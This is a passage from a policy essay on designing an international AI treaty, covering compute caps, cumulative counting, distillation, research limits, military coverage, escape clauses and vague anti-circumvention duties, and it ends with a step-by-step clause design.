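Cumulative counting, which applies a cap to all of a model's training together, is probably the easiest way to tighten an agreement. The MIRI draft defines a training run broadly enough to include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training a model against itself, but its caps apply to each run separately. The caps would therefore not forbid a long series of runs on one old model, although inspectors would have to approve each run above 10²² FLOP and could refuse.

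Inspectors could check cumulative compute totals using the records of monitored data centres. The training history of models that anyone can download is hard to trace, so a practical rule might allow a fixed amount of further training, whatever the model's past.

The allowance would eventually run out, which would also prevent useful repairs. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets the technical body exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities it considers safe, even above the main cap. Each exemption gives developers a reason to relabel their work, so a laboratory might describe a general model as a medical one. Supervising exempted runs would help, and the draft requires this above the cap.

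The draft addresses better methods, which counting does not, by requiring any run above 10²² FLOP to follow a list of approved techniques. These include model designs, training algorithms, and ways to select and generate data, so the list could cover better data and distillation, the two most important substitutes for compute. It leaves out prompting and other methods that do not change the trained model.

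Inspectors would compare the training code with a list of permitted methods before a run started. A method that wasn't on the list would also be a sign that somebody had done forbidden research. But this approach requires a developer to reveal its code to a rival's inspectors, works only for runs the inspectors know about, and holds back harmless improvements along with dangerous ones.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for training outside monitored sites, and more efficient chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would still be allowed. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited work, so a company could not avoid the restrictions by hiring a researcher in one country to use chips in another.

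American and Chinese officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier AI. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a small project on an alternative kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice large secret efforts but are much less confident about small ones.

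Limits on research would close the widest gap, but they would also have the most serious drawback, because they would restrict speech and science in ways that democracies normally avoid. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. The courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. Governments could offer researchers other jobs as well as penalising violations. In 1994 an international centre began to pay former Soviet weapons scientists for peaceful work, which gave them less reason to sell their skills.

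### Military and internal projects

A law that applies only when a company releases a model leaves out models it keeps for its own use. California's SB 53 partly covers these models by requiring the largest developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

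A training cap can cover such projects more easily because it takes effect before anyone decides how to use a model. Scher and colleagues apply their caps to each government's own projects and to every organisation within its jurisdiction. They make concessions on inspection instead, so foreign inspectors might get less physical access to a sensitive site and rely more on automated checks. If the technical body still could not tell whether the chips were being used for forbidden work, the owner would have to switch them off.

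Limiting the speed of connections between chips could make these checks less intrusive. With current methods, chips need much faster connections to train a large model than to run one. A military data centre with slow connections could analyse satellite images with an existing model but would struggle to train a new one. Inspectors would need to examine the network equipment rather than the images. Better methods for training over slow connections would weaken this safeguard, which is one reason the draft restricts research on such methods.

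Covering armies under special inspection rules seems much better than exempting them, even though states with few sensitive sites might resent the special treatment. An exemption would be easier to negotiate, but it would leave the most determined competitors outside the agreement.

### A lawful way out

A government may face pressures that the negotiators did not foresee. If it cannot respond lawfully, it may cheat. An *escape clause* lets a party exceed its limits temporarily under stated conditions. Horn and colleagues find that such a clause can be useful when imports surge, because a government is then most tempted to protect its industry through subsidies, and permission to raise the tariff reduces that temptation.

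For AI, the comparable moment might come when a non-party approaches the frontier. The parties could agree in advance that each may then train up to three times the normal cap if it gives notice and inspections continue, so that no party would have to hide a larger training run.

Maggi considers a more general arrangement in which a government may break its promise if it pays damages. This tends to work well when nobody knows in advance how valuable the promise will be. The best damages are less than the full harm to the other side and depend on both that harm and the gain to the government that breaks the promise. A firm obligation tends to be better when compensation is costly to arrange. Relying on compensation is a serious drawback here, because states have no obvious way to compensate one another for losing a lead in AI, and the third countries put at risk would get nothing.

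Under the MIRI draft, a state that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. It could still face sabotage or military strikes if it tried to build superintelligence. These harsh conditions are meant to stop a state from leaving and then racing ahead, but they would also give a government that wants to leave a strong reason to stay in and cheat instead.

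The payoffs in Gan's model, described earlier, illustrate this. Successful cheating is worth 3.2, and discovery leads to a race worth 1.0. Suppose a shock reduces the value of continued compliance for one state from 2.5 to 1.5, and cheats have a 60 per cent chance of getting caught in time. Cheating is then worth 0.4 × 3.2 + 0.6 × 1.0, or 1.88. The state will cheat if its only other alternative to compliance is a lawful exit worth 1.0, but it will openly use an escape clause worth 2.0 if the agreement has one.

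At that value, a party does better by using the clause than by cheating only if the chance of detection is above about 55 per cent, so escape clauses do not replace monitoring. In normal times, using the clause must also be worth no more than complying, or every party would use it. Even a full exit can be better than a secret breach, because the other parties get a warning, as the naval powers did from Japan in 1934.

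### Can a vague duty deter?

Inspectors can count chips, but they have no natural unit for measuring "capability" or "research that advances frontier AI". A reasonable objection to broad clauses is that each government would interpret them in its own favour. Vague terms might also lead honest laboratories to abandon useful work to be safe, and let dishonest ones argue about definitions. A government could use vague accusations to get inspectors into a rival's laboratories.

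A precise rule has the opposite weakness, because competitors can see exactly how far they can go without breaking it. Nvidia could design the H20 to fall just below the American notification limit because the government had published it. If the rule had also forbidden chips that defeated its purpose, Nvidia could not have been sure that the H20's score of 2,368 would be allowed.

*Trade Agreements, Incomplete Contracts and Offshoring* (Staiger, 2014) presents a model, developed with Maggi, of how a vague promise can work. A government might promise, for example, to protect an industry only if imports have caused it "substantial injury". Some cases are clear and others are open to argument. If the government's trading partner complains, a tribunal rules on what the two governments would have wanted, but it sometimes misjudges this.

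Suppose a government would gain 10 from protection it should not use, and defending a complaint would cost it 1. If it expects its partner to complain, it will use the protection only if the tribunal has more than a 10 per cent chance of wrongly ruling in its favour. If the chance is lower, the government does not use the protection and nobody complains. Few disputes can therefore mean that a vague rule is working.

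The best role for the tribunal depends on how much it knows. Maggi reports that a very well-informed tribunal should fill gaps in the agreement, a moderately well-informed one should interpret vague terms, and a poorly informed one should do neither. A tribunal should never set aside an obligation that the agreement states clearly.

Current tests of AI capability are too crude for the most ambitious of these roles. But a technical body could probably recognise extreme cases, such as a model trained within the cap that clearly outperformed every model trained above it. This supports combining a firm compute cap with a vague duty not to defeat its purpose. The cap would still apply when experts disagreed about capability, and the duty would make it risky to exploit an obvious gap.

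Consultation gives such a duty some force even before a ruling. Under Scher and colleagues' procedure, a state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. A refusal to explain would be useful information. If doubts remain, the complaining state can ask for an inspection of the suspected site, and the host must give access within 24 hours of the council's approval.

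But the draft requires consensus in the council for such an inspection, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. The model Staiger presents also assumes that governments always carry out the tribunal's rulings. With a veto and no reliable enforcement, a vague AI duty would deter mainly through the other side's possible response. The duty would be much stronger if the accused state could not vote on its own case.

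### One clause, step by step

A treaty might start with a single rule: no party may carry out or permit a training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. Negotiators could then add the devices one at a time.

1. **Cumulative counting.** A developer could put 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP into a model through five runs of 8 × 10²⁴. If the cap applies to all the training a model has received, the second run is already a breach.
2. **A limit on further training of old models.** Suppose a model received 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP before the treaty. If its past training did not count, a developer could add another 10²⁵. A separate allowance of 10²⁴ would permit repairs but prevent a major upgrade.
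3. **A rule on distillation.** A developer could use that old model to teach a new one, which might need only 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the treaty treats the student as a further version of its teacher, the student falls under the allowance of 10²⁴.
4. **An adjustable cap.** After a year of better methods, 10²⁵ FLOP might achieve what now takes 3 to 6 × 10²⁵. Lowering the cap to between 1.7 and 3.3 × 10²⁴ would cancel the gain.
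5. **Designation by capability.** A breakthrough between reviews might let a run of 10²⁴ FLOP match the best models above the original cap. Designation would impose security and reporting duties on that model, and the technical body could lower the cap before anyone trained a better one.
6. **Limits on methods and research.** Developers could still look for the next breakthrough. A list of approved techniques would stop them from using it in a monitored run, and research limits would try to stop them from finding it.
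7. **Military and internal coverage.** A government could claim that the rule applied only to commercial models. The treaty would close this gap by covering every run "for any purpose, whether or not anyone releases the model".
8. **A duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose.** A state could run a permitted model on a million chips for months to solve problems that the model could not solve quickly. No limit on training covers this, but a rival could demand an explanation.
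9. **An escape clause.** If a non-party trained a much larger model, a party might secretly break the cap to keep up. The clause would let it train a larger model openly, under inspection and up to a second limit.

The parties could still build chips for use after the treaty ended, unless they also accepted something like the annual production limits that Scher and colleagues allow their council to impose. Developers could also move to countries outside the treaty, so the parties would need to control chip exports and rentals and give those countries reasons to join.

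Negotiators who could not include all nine additions should probably start with cumulative counting, the allowance for old models and military coverage. These need few new definitions, and without them a government or developer could get round the cap almost immediately. An adjustable cap should come next, since the original number would mean little after a few years. Research limits could wait if *g* turned out to be low, but if research could substitute almost perfectly for compute, a treaty without them might not justify the cost of inspections.
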